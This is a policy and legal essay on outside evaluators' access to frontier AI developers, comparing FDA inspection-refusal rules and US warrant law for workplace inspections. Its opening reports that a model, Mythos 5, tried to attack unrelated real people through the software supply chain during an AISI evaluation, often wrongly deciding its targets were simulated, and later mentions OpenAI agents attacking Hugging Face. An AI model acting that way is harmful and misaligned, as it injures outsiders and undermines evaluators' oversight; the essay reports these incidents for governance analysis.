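That month, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during one of AISI's own cyber evaluations. The people had no connection to the task, and the model tried to reach them through the software supply chain (the shared code that other programs depend on). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations to find out why. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also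 frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The AISI team found similar results in models from other companies.

Safety is therefore a serious reason for suspending this kind of test, and it is easier to defend than trade secrecy because the people at risk are outsiders who never agreed to take part. Anthropic also paused some of its own higher-risk training for several weeks, which makes it less likely that safety was a pretext for keeping evaluators out.

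The arrangement's weakness is that the developer decides when testing stops and resumes. Another company could falsely claim a safety problem in its test environment just before a launch and declare it resolved just afterwards. An agreement could guard against this by requiring a written reason and a review date, and by limiting the halt to tests that could reach the internet. AISI's follow-up work shows that evaluators can learn a good deal about dangerous behaviour from simulations. A company that stopped outside tests while its own staff ran identical ones would also need to explain why the outside tests were more dangerous.

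If the danger is real, though, someone has to be able to stop the test immediately, and the developer may be the first to notice it. A rule that treated every halt as a refusal would give the developer a reason to let a dangerous test continue.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more permanent form of access on 12 September. In an essay calling for the industry to slow AI progress, he offered to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic, partly to verify any slowdown. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

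According to Krywko, Amodei's main terms would give the evaluators access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and let them publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

"Proprietary" could cover a great deal at a company whose training methods are nearly all confidential. If an evaluator found that a new training technique makes models more deceptive, Anthropic might want to redact the technique. Readers would then learn that a problem exists but not enough to check whether a competitor's model shares it. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, thinks that reserving a right to redact in the first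 proposal already gives up too much.

Both also doubt that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, join the staff for drinks on Fridays, and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Rotating the evaluators would reduce this risk, but it would also remove people who have learned where to look. Bank supervisors and accountants face the same trade-off.

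A right to publish is most useful after a refusal if it covers the refusal itself. A statement that "the company did not let us see the training logs for this model" reveals no secret, so none of Amodei's grounds for redaction should apply to it. Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI already go some way towards this. Evaluators also need protection against losing access for publishing such a statement. For example, the company could agree to give notice and written reasons before ending an evaluator's access, and to let the evaluator publish them.

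On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and not legally enforceable. A company that turned its auditor away would break a public promise to the president, but nobody could take it to court under the accord.

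Other laws might still apply. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that advertised its models as independently audited while keeping the auditor out could face a case over the advertising. The administration can also pressure a company by other means, as it did in June 2026 with an export-control directive on two Anthropic models. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes how it later eased the directive for a list of trusted partners. But such pressure depends on what the administration wants at the time, and in September it apparently wanted less outside testing, at least by the British.

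### Whether voluntary access is good enough

The best evidence for voluntary access is its speed. Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in early April 2026. AISI had already tested it, and by 15 April ministers had used the results in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) to warn companies about the growing threat of cyberattacks. Germany's cybersecurity agency had by then discussed the model with Anthropic but had no direct access to test it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The European Commission still had no access in May. A formal demand with a deadline and a right of appeal would probably have taken longer than AISI's arrangement.

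Supporters also argue that companies share more with a body that cannot punish them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warns that turning AISI into a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. This is plausible, since an engineer will probably speak more freely about a flaw to someone who can't issue a fine, but it is harder to prove because outsiders can't see what companies would have withheld from a regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri do report that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release testing. AISI has also published bad news despite depending on companies' goodwill, as the report on Mythos 5 shows.

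A developer can withdraw voluntary access when testing matters most. AISI had unusually good reasons to want access to Mythos 5.1, which had relaxed safeguards and came from a company whose previous model had attacked real people in AISI's own test. In 2024, before the Seoul AI summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* called for statutory powers to replace voluntary access, and the events of September 2026 made the case for those powers considerably stronger.

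The two positions could be reconciled if AISI kept its informal relationships and a separate regulator could demand access only when those relationships failed. The committee's proposal for a regulator distinct from AISI would fit this arrangement and largely answers the Tony Blair Institute's concern. Developers might become somewhat more guarded with AISI if they thought its findings would reach the regulator, so Parliament would need to decide what AISI could pass on.

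A British power of access would do less to resolve a conflict with Washington. If the White House asked Anthropic to withhold a model and a British regulator ordered the company to provide it, Anthropic would have to refuse one of them. The company is based in San Francisco, and the US government has already restricted two of its models, so it would probably refuse the British regulator. The UK would then have to decide whether to punish an American company for doing what the US government had asked.

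## Drug factories: how US law defines delaying and refusing an inspection

US drug law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) take a drug off the market simply because its maker refused an inspection. No AI law now in force gives a regulator this power. If a drug factory delays, denies, limits or refuses an FDA inspection, the drugs it makes count as "adulterated", the same legal label that covers contaminated drugs, and the FDA doesn't have to show that anything is wrong with them. Congress passed this rule in 2012, so the agency has had more than a decade to work out which kinds of obstruction it covers.

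### What inspectors may see

Section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, part of *Title 21* of the U.S. Code, lets FDA inspectors enter a factory or warehouse at reasonable times and inspect it "within reasonable limits and in a reasonable manner". They must first show their credentials and give a written notice to whoever is in charge. At a drug factory they may examine everything that bears on whether the drugs comply with the Act, including records, processes and controls. Unlike South Korean officials entering an AI company's offices, they don't need a complaint or a suspected breach.

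Inspectors have no right to see financial data, prices, most personnel files, some research data, or sales data other than shipment records. A factory can therefore black out its prices before handing over a document, but not the results of a purity test. The EU's rules on access to AI models have no comparable list of exclusions.

Refusing entry or inspection is an offence under section 301(f), and section 301(e) covers refusing access to certain records. A first offence is a misdemeanour that carries up to a year in prison, and prosecutors generally don't have to prove intent. If a factory in the United States keeps inspectors out, the FDA can also ask a court for a warrant, but neither prosecution nor a warrant is much use against a factory in India or China.

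### Why the drugs count as adulterated

Section 501(j), the 2012 rule, applies to any drug made, processed, packed or held at a site whose owner, operator or agent obstructs an inspection in one of the four ways. Congress extended the rule to medical devices in 2017. The Act bans the sale of adulterated drugs across state lines, and the government can seize them or stop them at the border.

The drugs may be good, but without this rule, a factory with contaminated drugs could do better by keeping inspectors out than by letting them find the contamination.

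The FDA has also used a weaker argument. *FDA Warns Chinese Drug Testing Facility for Refusing Inspection* (Brennan, 2019) quotes the agency as saying that a foreign factory's refusal, "combined with other evidence", makes it appear that its products are made in insanitary conditions. A refusal would probably carry similar weight under the EU's interim measures or the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders. Section 501(j), by contrast, doesn't require other evidence.

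For example, a Mexican maker of glycerin, an ingredient in many medicines, refused an inspection that the FDA had announced in advance. According to *Refusal to Permit Inspection*, the FDA noted in its warning letter that glycerin contaminated with diethylene glycol had killed people. This explained why the inspection mattered, but section 501(j) did not require the FDA to show that this company's glycerin was contaminated.

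### Delay, denial, limitation and refusal

Congress did not define the four words but told the FDA to explain them in guidance. The latest version, *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device Inspection* (2024), replaced guidance from 2014. It is not legally binding, but it explains how the FDA interprets the law.

A factory delays an inspection if it unreasonably holds up the scheduling, the visit itself or the production of records. It denies an inspection if it prevents inspectors from starting or finishing, including by lying to them. It limits an inspection if it lets inspectors in but stops them from seeing some of what the law allows them to see. Refusal includes passive behaviour, such as not unlocking a door. The categories overlap, and FDA guidance lists a factory that never answers the agency's attempts to arrange a visit as an example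 of both delay and refusal.

The FDA pairs many of its examples of obstruction with explanations that it might accept.

| What the factory does | Explanation the FDA might accept |
|---|---|
| Asks to postpone an agreed date | It runs production only once a month and wants the inspectors to see it |
| Keeps inspectors out of a production area | They must first put on protective clothing under the factory's documented procedure, or complete legally required safety training |
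| Produces records late | There are a great many of them, they are stored elsewhere, they need translating, or workers are using them in production |
| Bars photographs | Photography would damage the product, for example because of its chemical properties |
| Does not let an unannounced inspection start | The factory is closed for scheduled maintenance, or the right staff are not immediately available |

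Leaving inspectors in a conference room without the documents or people they need can also count as delay, if the wait is unreasonably long and interferes with their work. Minor delays are generally acceptable when staff are honestly trying to help.

Many of the FDA's examples are forms of constructive refusal. A factory might send its staff home and tell the inspector it isn't making anything that day. It might stop production for the whole visit, or let inspectors watch for only an unreasonably short time. It might hand over a spreadsheet after deleting some columns, or lock the file so the FDA can't search or sort it. An AI developer could do much the same by giving evaluators test logs with the failed tests removed.

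Real cases often combine several of these. Tianjin Darentang, a Chinese maker of herbal medicines, blacked out the weights of ingredients in its production records, stopped inspectors from photographing dirty filling machines and refused to let them into the manufacturing rooms (RAPS, 2024). New Life Pharma, in New Jersey, kept inspectors out of two parts of the production suite labelled "Area Not in Use" and told them they had no authority to enter (BioSpace).

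The guidance doesn't set a number of hours or days after which a delay becomes unreasonable. By contrast, under an FDA import alert that PharmaCompass reproduces, a foreign food factory has refused an inspection if it doesn't permit one within 24 hours of the request, unless the two sides have agreed on another period. A fixed deadline makes a refusal easier to prove, but the drug guidance can allow for a factory that needs three days to fetch records from another city.

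### Who has to explain

The phrase "without reasonable explanation" appears repeatedly in the FDA's examples. The inspector has to record what happened but does not have to work out why. A factory that wants the FDA to excuse a delay has to give the reason.

A good reason may not excuse the whole delay. When a factory produces records late, the length of the delay should also be reasonable, and the factory and the FDA should agree on it. A company with 10,000 pages to copy might reasonably need a week, but would have trouble explaining two months. Even if its explanation satisfies section 501(j), the factory may still face penalties under other laws.

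When the FDA schedules an inspection, it tries to work around bad weather, security problems, holidays and, where appropriate, production schedules. This should leave a factory with fewer genuine reasons to object to the date.

The FDA's list of explanations does not include trade secrecy. The agency accepts that its inspectors may collect trade secrets, which are protected mostly by federal limits on what officials can disclose afterwards. The EU's rules for AI models take a similar approach. A drug factory can require inspectors to wear protective clothing in a sterile room, which is a form of managed access because they still see the room.

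The factory's burden to explain itself comes mostly from the FDA's guidance. Section 501(j) does not mention explanations, so a factory depends partly on the FDA's willingness to accept one. If the government took a US factory to court, it would normally have to prove the delay or refusal. Its task is easier at the border, where it can turn away a drug that merely "appears" to be adulterated.

### Import alerts

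The FDA cannot force a foreign factory to admit its inspectors, but it can block the factory's products at the US border. It does this with an import alert, a notice that allows its staff to detain shipments from listed companies without examining them. The FDA's *Import Alert 66-79* (2026) covers foreign drug factories that refuse inspection. Companies on the alert's "Red List" generally stay there until the FDA has completed an inspection, and a listing typically covers all of a company's drugs.

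An importer can ask the FDA to release a particular shipment, but must provide evidence that the drugs do not appear to be adulterated. This is hard when the charge is about the factory's conduct, because a laboratory test showing that the tablets are pure does not disprove that charge.

To leave the list, a company has to show that it has resolved the refusal. It can send reports of inspections by private bodies, but the FDA uses these only to decide which factories to inspect first, so an audit by a firm the company chose cannot replace the FDA's own inspection.

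*Six Asian Firms Blocked for Refusing FDA Inspections* (Brennan, 2018) reports that in August 2018 the FDA listed a group of six companies, four Chinese, one Indian and one South Korean, for failing to allow inspections.

An import alert does less to a company that ships nothing to the United States. The FDA's *Shanghai Institute of Pharmaceutical Industry* (2019), a warning letter, describes a testing laboratory whose results supported several applications to sell generic drugs. The FDA planned to inspect the laboratory from 29 November to 4 December 2018, and on the last day the laboratory refused in writing. In the letter, sent almost nine months later on 29 August 2019, the FDA warned that it might withhold approval of new applications that relied on the laboratory, which would mostly hurt the laboratory's customers. The letter did not mention an import alert.

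An AI regulator would have a similar problem, since a foreign developer can sell access to its model over the internet without shipping anything through a port. The regulator would need another point of control, such as the data centres that run the model or the businesses that resell it.

### From refusal to removal: Divi's Laboratories

Divi's Laboratories, an Indian company that makes active pharmaceutical ingredients (the substances that give medicines their effect), let FDA inspectors in but withheld records. The agency inspected the company's factory near Visakhapatnam from 29 November to 6 December 2016, according to the FDA's *Divi's Laboratories Ltd. (Unit II)* (2017).

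The inspectors asked for the audit trails from the equipment that tested drugs for the US market. An audit trail is an automatic log of who ran, changed or deleted a test. Divi's gave them spreadsheets with highlighted cells, inconsistent date formats and no timestamps, which the FDA considered signs of manipulation. The inspectors and their supervisor explained at least twice that these were not the original records. The company said it could not provide the originals and gave no reasonable explanation.

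The inspectors then told Divi's that they would document this as a refusal, and the company acknowledged it. The inspectors also received only some of the records they requested from the research laboratories, and found at least one of the missing records shredded in the trash.

Divi's sent a detailed response on 24 December and promised two more submissions, due by 31 January and 31 March. On 20 March 2017, without waiting for the last submission, the FDA placed the factory on import alert 99-32, for foreign companies that refused inspection, and import alert 66-40, for drug companies with poor manufacturing practices. In a conference call a week later, Divi's Laboratories (2017) told investors that the alert "came as a surprise", because the company understood that the FDA usually sent a warning letter first. The warning letter followed on 13 April and gave the company 15 working days to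 reply.

In July Divi's announced that the FDA had moved to lift the alert for refusing inspection. On 14 November the FDA's website showed that the agency had removed the other alert too, Business Standard reported. The company therefore spent just under eight months under at least one alert.

After the inspection ended on 6 December, the company could still ship drugs from the factory for 104 days before the alerts. According to BioPharm International, on 6 June 2016 a representative of another company, Baoying County Fukang Medical Appliance, refused to give inspectors information about microbiological testing, and the FDA imposed import alerts 106 days later, on 20 September.

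The two alerts also make it hard to tell how much the refusal alone mattered. The FDA had found serious problems with the factory's tests and data, and would have had grounds for the manufacturing alert even if Divi's had handed over every record.

### Requests for records from a distance

The FDA can also demand records before an inspection or in place of one. Section 704(a)(4) requires drug and device manufacturers to supply, at their own expense, any records that an inspector could have examined on site. The agency must describe the records it wants and give its reasons.

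The FDA treats a mandatory remote assessment as part of its inspection system. If a company ignores a request for one, its drugs may count as adulterated, just as if it had turned inspectors away. The import alert for refusing inspection also applies to companies that refuse to respond to a remote assessment. RAPS reports that Yangzhou Hongshengding Chemical, a Chinese drugmaker, received a warning letter after failing to answer several emails. Aeroflex, a Brazilian company, received one for ignoring a request from October 2025 and several follow-ups.

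In a more recent case, apparently from 2026, the FDA emailed such a request to two Chinese makers of drug ingredients on 17 June, according to BioSpace's *FDA warns Chinese providers of compounding APIs over record-request refusals*. One of them, Tianjin Healthcare Medical Technology, replied a week later that it would stop making the products for the US market and would not provide the documents. The FDA repeated its request the next day because ingredients the company had already shipped were still within their expiry date. The company refused again.

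The other company, Chongqing Qiancan Technology, cancelled its FDA registration on 29 June, told the agency the next day that it could not meet the requirements, and registered again on 13 July. If leaving the market had ended its duty to provide records, the company could have avoided the request and returned two weeks later.

The FDA issued import alerts against both companies on 26 August, ten weeks after its first email, and invited them to schedule inspections.

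Remote requests for records still seem to lead to only a small share of the FDA's warning letters. Hartmann and Oestreich (2026), in *Trends In FDA FY 2025 Warning Letters*, count 303 letters about drugs and biological products in fiscal year 2025. Inspections led to 135 of them, and reviews of websites, labels and advertising led to another 143, so at most 25 came from records requests.

Reviewing records is also a weaker check than a visit. The inspectors at Divi's knew what original audit trails should look like, and they found a shredded record in the trash because they were in the building. Someone reading the same spreadsheets in Washington might have noticed the missing timestamps but would not have found that record.

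### Unannounced visits, and when the FDA cannot travel

The FDA usually gives drug factories in the United States no notice of routine inspections, but it has given foreign factories up to 12 weeks, according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). In fiscal year 2023, it announced nearly 90% of its foreign inspections in advance, according to White & Case's *FDA Foreign Inspections*. A factory with 12 weeks' notice can clean the building and tidy up its records. Divi's had switched on the audit trails for some systems only the day before its inspection.

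On 6 May 2025, the day after an executive order from President Trump, the FDA announced, without giving details, that it would make more unannounced visits abroad, building on a pilot programme in India and China. It can do this at drug factories under its existing powers, since section 704 never required it to give notice. It cannot do the same for most inspections of medical device factories, which the Act requires it to announce in advance, both in the US and abroad.

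Surprise visits prevent a factory from stalling over the date, but they give it better reasons for a slow start. For example, its quality manager may really be on holiday. Inspectors visiting a foreign factory also need permission to enter the country, and its government may not keep the visit secret.

Sometimes the FDA itself is the reason an inspection doesn't happen, as in March 2020, when it stopped most foreign inspections because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Section 501(j) does not apply then, because nobody at the factory has delayed anything. Drugs already on the market can stay there, but approval of a new drug may take longer if the FDA cannot inspect the factory.

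The agency can use records to meet the requirements for an inspection before approval or a routine inspection afterwards, or to confirm that a company has fixed problems from an earlier visit. It keeps the right to inspect in person later. In some cases it can also use inspection reports from foreign regulators it trusts.

Companies already on the Red List generally need an FDA inspection to get off it, and White & Case reports that the agency has a staff shortage and a significant backlog of inspections. A company that refused an inspection in January and agreed to one in February could lose months of US sales while it waits for an inspector. The launch condition in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill carries a similar risk for AI developers.

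### Drug shortages and stubborn companies

Blocking a factory's drugs can harm patients if few other companies make them. The FDA therefore exempts some products. It exempted ten of Divi's products from the start, according to Business Standard's *USFDA exempts 10 products from Import Alert*. They included the epilepsy drugs levetiracetam and lamotrigine, the cancer drug capecitabine and an ingredient of an HIV medicine. In April the company said the agency had exempted another 11, EximGuru (2017) reports. The FDA probably made these exemptions mainly to avoid shortages.

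The FDA also tries to learn about shortages early. In its warning letter, the agency asked Divi's to contact the FDA's drug shortage staff before doing anything likely to disrupt supplies. The agency must also promptly send its shortage experts a copy of any inspection report that describes bad conditions at a factory making certain drugs, including any that have been on the official shortage list in the past five years.

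These exemptions weaken the penalty most for the suppliers patients most depend on. The sole supplier of a cancer drug can reasonably expect the FDA to keep exempting it, even though the drug comes from the same factory, with the same missing records, as the blocked products. The company still has something to lose, because its other products stay blocked and the FDA can withhold new approvals. A regulator could treat a widely used AI model similarly, by letting hospitals that already rely on it keep using it while barring new customers and new versions.

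The penalty's effect also depends on how much a company wants to sell in the United States. Divi's wanted to, and was off both alerts within a year. Beijing Shunxin Meihua Bio-technical has been subject to detention since July 2014 for refusing an inspection, and was still on the Red List in May 2026. Baoying County Fukang was also still on the list, almost ten years after it was added. The border controls have presumably kept both companies' drugs away from American patients, but have not secured an inspection of either company.

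## Workplace inspections: when a US business may demand a warrant

An American business can usually turn away a government safety inspector who has no warrant without committing an offence. But if a drug factory refuses an FDA inspection, its products count as adulterated. The right to demand a warrant comes from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches and allows warrants only on "probable cause". Congress can't remove this right by statute, so any law that sends officials into an AI developer's offices has to allow for it.

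### Marshall v. Barlow's

On 11 September 1975, an inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, went into an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho, showed his credentials and asked to see the working areas. Bill Barlow, who ran the business, asked whether anyone had complained about it. Nobody had, and the company had just turned up in OSHA's selection process. Barlow then asked for a warrant and, because the inspector had none, kept him out of the employees' area. These facts come from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978).

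The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 let officials enter workplaces "without delay" at reasonable times and didn't mention warrants. Three months after Barlow first refused to admit an inspector, the government obtained a court order requiring him to do so. He refused again and sued. In May 1978 the Supreme Court ruled for him by five votes to three, holding that the Act was unconstitutional insofar as it allowed inspections without a warrant or its equivalent.

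The majority reasoned that the Fourth Amendment protects commercial buildings as well as homes. The amendment was a response to British customs officers who searched colonial merchants' premises at will. An inspector without a warrant "stands in no better position than a member of the public" and may look only at what the public can see. Employees can report what they see in the working areas, but their presence there doesn't entitle officials to enter without a warrant.

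The government's best practical argument was that inspections need surprise, because an owner who sends an inspector away can hide or fix some violations before the inspector returns. The majority replied that a judge could issue a warrant without telling the business first (*ex parte*), and that most owners would let inspectors in anyway.

The Court tried to confine its ruling to OSHA, saying that the reasonableness of other inspection laws would depend on each law's enforcement needs and privacy guarantees. Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Invalidates Warrantless Entry Under OSHA* (1978) still warned that the decision could substantially affect environmental inspections.

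### Why the warrant is easy to get

OSHA can get an administrative warrant with much less than police, who need evidence linking a building to a crime before they can search it. One way is to show that it chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as how many people work in each industry in an area and how often the agency wants to inspect businesses of that type. A worker's complaint or other specific evidence can also justify a warrant.

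The standard is lower because routine inspections look for hazards that nobody has reported yet, and OSHA could never make one if it first needed evidence of a hazard. The warrant is still useful to the owner because a judge checks that officials aren't singling the business out, for example over its owner's politics, and the owner learns from the warrant what the inspectors may examine. In Barlow's case, the government had applied for a court order without describing its inspection programme or explaining why his company was part of it.

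In the dissent, Justice John Paul Stevens argued that the Constitution prohibits warrants without probable cause, which a routine inspection by definition lacks. He would have asked only whether the inspections were reasonable, and would have allowed them without a warrant.

### What OSHA does after a refusal

A federal regulation, 29 CFR 1903.4, reproduced by FindLaw, sets out what an OSHA inspector must do when a business refuses all or part of an inspection. The inspector must stop the visit or limit it to the areas, records and interviews to which nobody objects. The inspector then tries to find out why the business refused and immediately reports the refusal and the reason to the local area director, who consults the agency's lawyers. The lawyers can ask a court to compel the inspection ("compulsory process"), preferably through an *ex parte* warrant, which is issued without hearing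 from the business.

An employer doesn't have to give a reason for demanding a warrant. Asking why is still worthwhile, because an owner who only wants a lawyer present might agree to a visit the next day without anyone having to go to court.

The regulation mentions *ex parte* warrants because a federal district court held, six months after *Barlow's*, that the existing rule didn't allow the government to seek them. When it rewrote the rule, OSHA (1980) explained that the Supreme Court had already said such warrants might become necessary for surprise inspections.

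OSHA should seek a warrant before the first visit if its officials consider that desirable or necessary. The regulation gives three examples:

- the employer's past conduct suggests that it will refuse;
- the workplace is so far away that returning for a warrant would waste a lot of time;
- the inspection needs special equipment or outside experts who would be hard to bring back.

An AI agency with the same rule could get a warrant in advance almost every time, because testing a frontier model nearly always requires experts and a lot of computing power.

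OSHA can demand records or testimony in writing without first going to a judge. Under its *Field Operations Manual*, an area director or regional administrator can sign this demand, called an administrative subpoena. If the employer ignores it, OSHA has to ask a court to enforce it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Section 350.50 Objection to Inspection* copies the federal refusal procedure almost word for word into the state's workplace rules. The legislators who wrote the state's AI audit law could have borrowed from it the duties to ask the reason for a refusal and to report it.

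### What it costs to defy a court order

A business that keeps inspectors out after a judge has issued a warrant risks being held in contempt of court. In March 2015, Missouri's health department reported that an employee of Martin Foundry, in Kansas City, had an elevated blood lead level. The company turned OSHA's inspectors away on 27 March and still didn't cooperate when they returned with a warrant on 7 April, according to the trade magazine ISHN. The court ordered the defendants to repay $10,778 of the government's costs and fined the company and one individual $1,000 each, the U.S. Department of Labor reported. Three outside consultants who had wilfully impeded the inspection had to pay $2,000 each. The total for the defendants was $18,778, not counting their own legal fees.

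Courts can also fine a business for each day it defies a warrant. On 19 November 1984, a magistrate issued a warrant for OSHA to inspect Ottman Custom Processors, and on 14 December the government asked for a contempt ruling (Caffrey, *Secretary of Labor v. Ottman Custom Processors, Inc.*, 1985). On 15 May 1985, almost six months after the warrant was issued, the judge ordered the company and its president to pay $300 a day until they complied, according to the First Circuit appeals court's 1986 decision in the same case.

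A court can also hold a business in contempt for withholding documents. OSHA's *Federal court holds Nebraska contractor in contempt, orders daily fine* (2024) describes a roofing contractor who stalled for nearly a year over records of a worker's fall. The court threatened him with a fine of $100 a day and warned that he could go to jail if he kept ignoring it.

Fines of this size would be too small to matter much to a frontier developer. But a judge sets a coercive fine at whatever level is likely to make the particular defendant comply, and could demand millions of dollars a day from a company with billions in revenue. The delay is a greater problem for an AI regulator, since even the 11 days between the two visits to Martin Foundry could use up much of the time before a model's launch.

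### Closely regulated industries

Inspectors don't always need a warrant in industries that governments have long supervised closely. The Supreme Court first recognised this exception for liquor sellers in 1970, then extended it to gun dealers in 1972, mining in 1981 and automobile junkyards in 1987. People who enter such a business know they will be subject to inspections, and a gun dealer accepts them along with a federal licence.

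The junkyard case, *New York v. Burger* (1987), began when five police officers entered Joseph Burger's yard in Brooklyn at about noon on 17 November 1982. They asked for his licence and the book in which he had to record vehicles and parts, but he had neither. The officers copied down identification numbers, checked them against a police computer, and found that some of the vehicles and parts were stolen. Burger argued that the officers should have had a warrant, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him.

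The Court held that a warrantless inspection of a closely regulated business is reasonable if it meets three conditions:

- the government has a "substantial" interest in regulating the business;
- warrantless inspections are necessary to the regulatory scheme;
- the law is an adequate substitute for a warrant, because it tells owners to expect inspections for specific purposes and limits when, where and what officials may inspect.

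New York's law met all three. Car theft was a serious problem in the state, stolen parts passed through junkyards too quickly for inspectors to wait for a warrant, and the law limited inspections to business hours and to the vehicles, parts and records it covered.

How long an industry has been regulated matters, but doesn't decide whether inspectors need a warrant. New York had regulated car dismantlers specifically only since 1973, although it had regulated junk shops for at least 140 years. The justices also repeated the point from the mining case that, if only the age of regulation counted, inspectors would always need a warrant to enter a plant in a new industry such as nuclear power, however dangerous the plant and however careful the inspection law.

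The exception doesn't always allow officials to force their way in. In the 1970 liquor case, the Court disapproved of the search because Congress had set a penalty for refusing entry but had not authorised entry without a warrant as an alternative. A legislature that wants inspectors to enter over the owner's objection therefore has to say so. States can also be stricter than the federal courts. New York's highest court rejected the exception under the state constitution in *People v. Scott* (1992), so *New York v. Burger* no longer settles the question there.

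### Los Angeles v. Patel

Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. An operator who refused could get up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. A group of motel operators and a lodging association sued in 2003, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them five to four in *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al.* (2015).

The majority held that a business must have a chance to put its objections to a neutral decision-maker, known as "precompliance review", before it faces a penalty for refusing. The Los Angeles ordinance let police arrest a hotel operator on the spot for refusing. Even if officers had searched the same hotel ten times a day for three months without finding anything, the owner could object only by risking arrest.

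The decision left police several ways to inspect a register. An officer can write out a subpoena without evidence of a violation, and a hearing is necessary only if the hotel objects. An officer who reasonably suspects that the owner will alter the register can guard it until the hearing or get an *ex parte* warrant. Stanford Law School's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) explains that the city lost the power to check any register at any time without a particular reason, but could still compromise by using something like a subpoena. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought even this was excessive for a look through a guest register.

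The majority also refused to treat hotels as closely regulated. The Supreme Court had put only four industries in that category in 45 years, and hotels, unlike those four, were not "intrinsically dangerous". Little, in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, reads the decision as setting a rule for most government inspection programmes, and says it appears to narrow the exception for closely regulated industries. Lower federal courts have nonetheless applied the exception well beyond those four industries, including to drug manufacturers and trucking companies.

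### A law that sends government inspectors to AI developers

Suppose Congress let a federal agency inspect every company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law would be easiest to defend if it required a warrant whenever a company objected. The agency could publish a plan to visit every such company once a year and after any serious incident, and a judge could issue warrants based on that plan. So few companies train these models that the agency could inspect them all, and none could claim that officials had singled it out. The warrant would have to specify what the inspectors could examine, which matters to a company whose servers hold millions of private conversations.

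Officials don't need a warrant to examine whatever the public can, so they could open an ordinary account and test a released model. They would need legal authority, or the developer's consent, to see the weights, an unreleased model or a version without safety filters.

A law that let inspectors in without a warrant would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes government approval for frontier models, suggests random or routine audits of large data centres to detect illegal training. It notes that several leading proposals depend on officials or outside auditors being able to inspect developers' facilities. Selecting data centres at random would satisfy the requirement for neutral criteria, but the agency would still need warrants unless AI counted as a closely regulated industry.

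The government's strongest argument that frontier AI is a closely regulated industry is the comparison with nuclear power. A new industry can count as closely regulated if it poses enormous risks and the rules are comprehensive. A licensing system would strengthen the argument, such as the one in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which would let only developers who submit to oversight train potentially risky models. A developer that accepted such a licence would be in much the same position as a gun dealer. The government could also argue that it needs surprise inspections because a developer can delete logs or replace a model within minutes.

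The government would probably have little trouble showing a substantial interest. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) covers free-speech limits on AI licensing rather than searches, but it concludes from precedent that courts will consider preventing AI risks important enough to justify regulation. According to the paper, courts will probably take AI-assisted biological weapons seriously, but some may find the loss of control over AI too abstract.

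The developer would rely on *Patel*. AI companies have no long history of inspection, and most of the American laws that cover them require published safety frameworks and incident reports rather than visits. An inspection law alone probably couldn't make an industry closely regulated, since the exception would then cover any business that Congress chose to inspect. The developer would add that a chatbot business, like a hotel, isn't intrinsically dangerous just because customers can misuse what it offers. Its best argument is that the government doesn't need to inspect without a warrant, because it can get an *ex parte* warrant and still arrive unannounced.

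The developer has the stronger argument for now. A few years of licensing and regular inspections would strengthen the government's case, and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 already makes the comparison with hotels less convincing. But Congress would gain little by testing the point in court, because an agency with a published plan can easily get a warrant.

A daily fine like the one in the FRONTIER Act could also make even a sensible objection very expensive. The government could reply that the developer doesn't have to pay until a court has ruled. The developer would answer that a right to object means little if the fine keeps growing during the hearing. Congress could avoid this dispute by pausing the fine while a prompt, good-faith challenge is pending and requiring a ruling within, say, ten days.

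The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would make government testing a condition of releasing a model, so the government might argue that a developer consents to the tests by choosing to release one. In *Barlow's*, the majority refused to treat ordinary business across state lines as consent to a search. A court might be more willing to find consent in an application to release a potentially dangerous model. But the developer should still be able to contest an excessive demand, such as one for the source code of unrelated products, before it misses its launch date.

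### A law that requires private auditors

The Fourth Amendment restrains governments, so a private auditor working under a contract normally needs no warrant. To challenge an audit law under the amendment, a developer would first have to show that the law made the auditor an agent of the government.

This would be hard to show in Illinois, where the developer hires the auditor and the state normally sees only a redacted report. Federal law has also long required public companies to have their accounts audited, and accountants do these audits without warrants.

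The developer's strongest precedent is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), in which private railways tested their workers for drugs and alcohol under federal rules. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied, even to tests that the rules authorised but didn't require, because the government had strongly encouraged the testing and wanted access to the results. Illinois goes further, since it requires the audit, gives the auditor a right to materials and can sue a developer that doesn't comply. An important difference is that the railway workers had little choice about being tested, whereas an AI developer hires its own auditor and can refuse a particular request without anyone entering by force.

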